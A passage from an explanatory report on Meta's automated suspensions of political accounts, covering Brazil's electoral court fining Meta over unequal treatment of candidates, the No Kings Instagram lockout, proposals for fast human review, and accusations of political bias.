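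On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. A majority of the judges backed the order the next day (Kusumoto, *TSE forma maioria para determinar que Meta não interfira em conteúdo*, 2026). Meta missed a 72-hour deadline to show what it had done. On 19 October, the court gave it another 24 hours and raised the possible daily fine to 1 million reais (Gazeta de Novo, *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta dar informações sobre igualdade de campanhas*, 2026).

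Meta answered with a list of 17 measures. One was a promise that a person would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The court had already ordered this, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026). Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

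Lula won the runoff on 25 October. On 10 November, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.3 million) for complying late and incompletely with its orders. The judges said there was no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the result, and that such a finding would need "compelling evidence of intent", according to ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026).

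The ruling doesn't show that Meta treated the candidates equally either. The court complained that Meta had admitted faults in its tools but answered with general assurances, so the judges could not check whether it had fixed them. The electoral prosecutor's office had also argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this weakened Meta's technical explanation. Lourenço (2026) reports in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season* that Brazil's Federal Police opened an investigation on the day of the ruling into possible manipulation of algorithms to help or hurt candidates.

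### Who should get a fast human review?

Two-hour reviews are easy to provide for two presidential campaigns, and Meta promised them only for the campaigns' advertising accounts. A similar promise in the United States would not have covered No Kings or Nixon's page. Even if it had, a review that took the full two hours would have ended at 3:30 pm, after the No Kings page had come back. The review could still have shortened the organizers' lockout by about two hours if they had regained access as soon as it ended.

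The coalition asked for much more than this, wanting a person to review, within one hour, every automated action on content related to the midterms. At that scale, software would probably have to decide which content was related. Reviewing every account closure would avoid this problem but require many reviewers. In the first half of 2025, Instagram closed about 240,000 accounts a day in the EU alone. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 840 people working around the clock, mostly on accounts that were probably fake.

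A shorter list of candidates, parties, election offices and established civic groups would be manageable. A person could review these accounts before a suspension instead of after it, except in emergencies such as an apparent hijacking. However, the list would favour organisations that are already well known. It might leave out a neighbourhood group planning its first march, and the coalition itself demanded that Meta prevent such suspensions for "any account" (DeFrank, 2026, *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*). Prominent accounts can also spread a lot of false information, so being on the list should guarantee a quick decision but not protect an account from suspension.

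### Accusations of political intent

Meta's critics saw the No Kings suspension as more than a technical error. *Tell Meta*, a petition by the media campaign group Free Press, accuses the company of using AI as an excuse while yielding to the Trump administration. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) started its own investigation.

Critics can point to Meta's connections to Trump. Meta donated $1 million to his second inauguration and $5 million to his White House ballroom. In October 2025, after a request from the Justice Department, it removed a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago. Legum also lists other admitted errors that affected Trump's opponents, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the administration or its allies had contacted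 the company about No Kings.

None of this shows that anyone at Meta chose to suspend No Kings. Meta acted on a government request in the Chicago case, but there is no public evidence of a request here. A list of mistakes affecting Trump's critics is weak evidence of bias without a comparable count for his supporters. Meta disables so many accounts that some errors would affect prominent critics by chance.

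Even an honest mistake could be part of a politically uneven pattern. A rule against sudden bursts of activity would mostly affect whichever side was holding more mass events, even if its designers had never thought about politics. Outsiders would need to know how often Meta wrongly suspends comparable accounts on each side to test for this. In Brazil, the court gave Lula's coalition access to Meta's compliance documents but kept technical details of the company's AI filters confidential as trade secrets.
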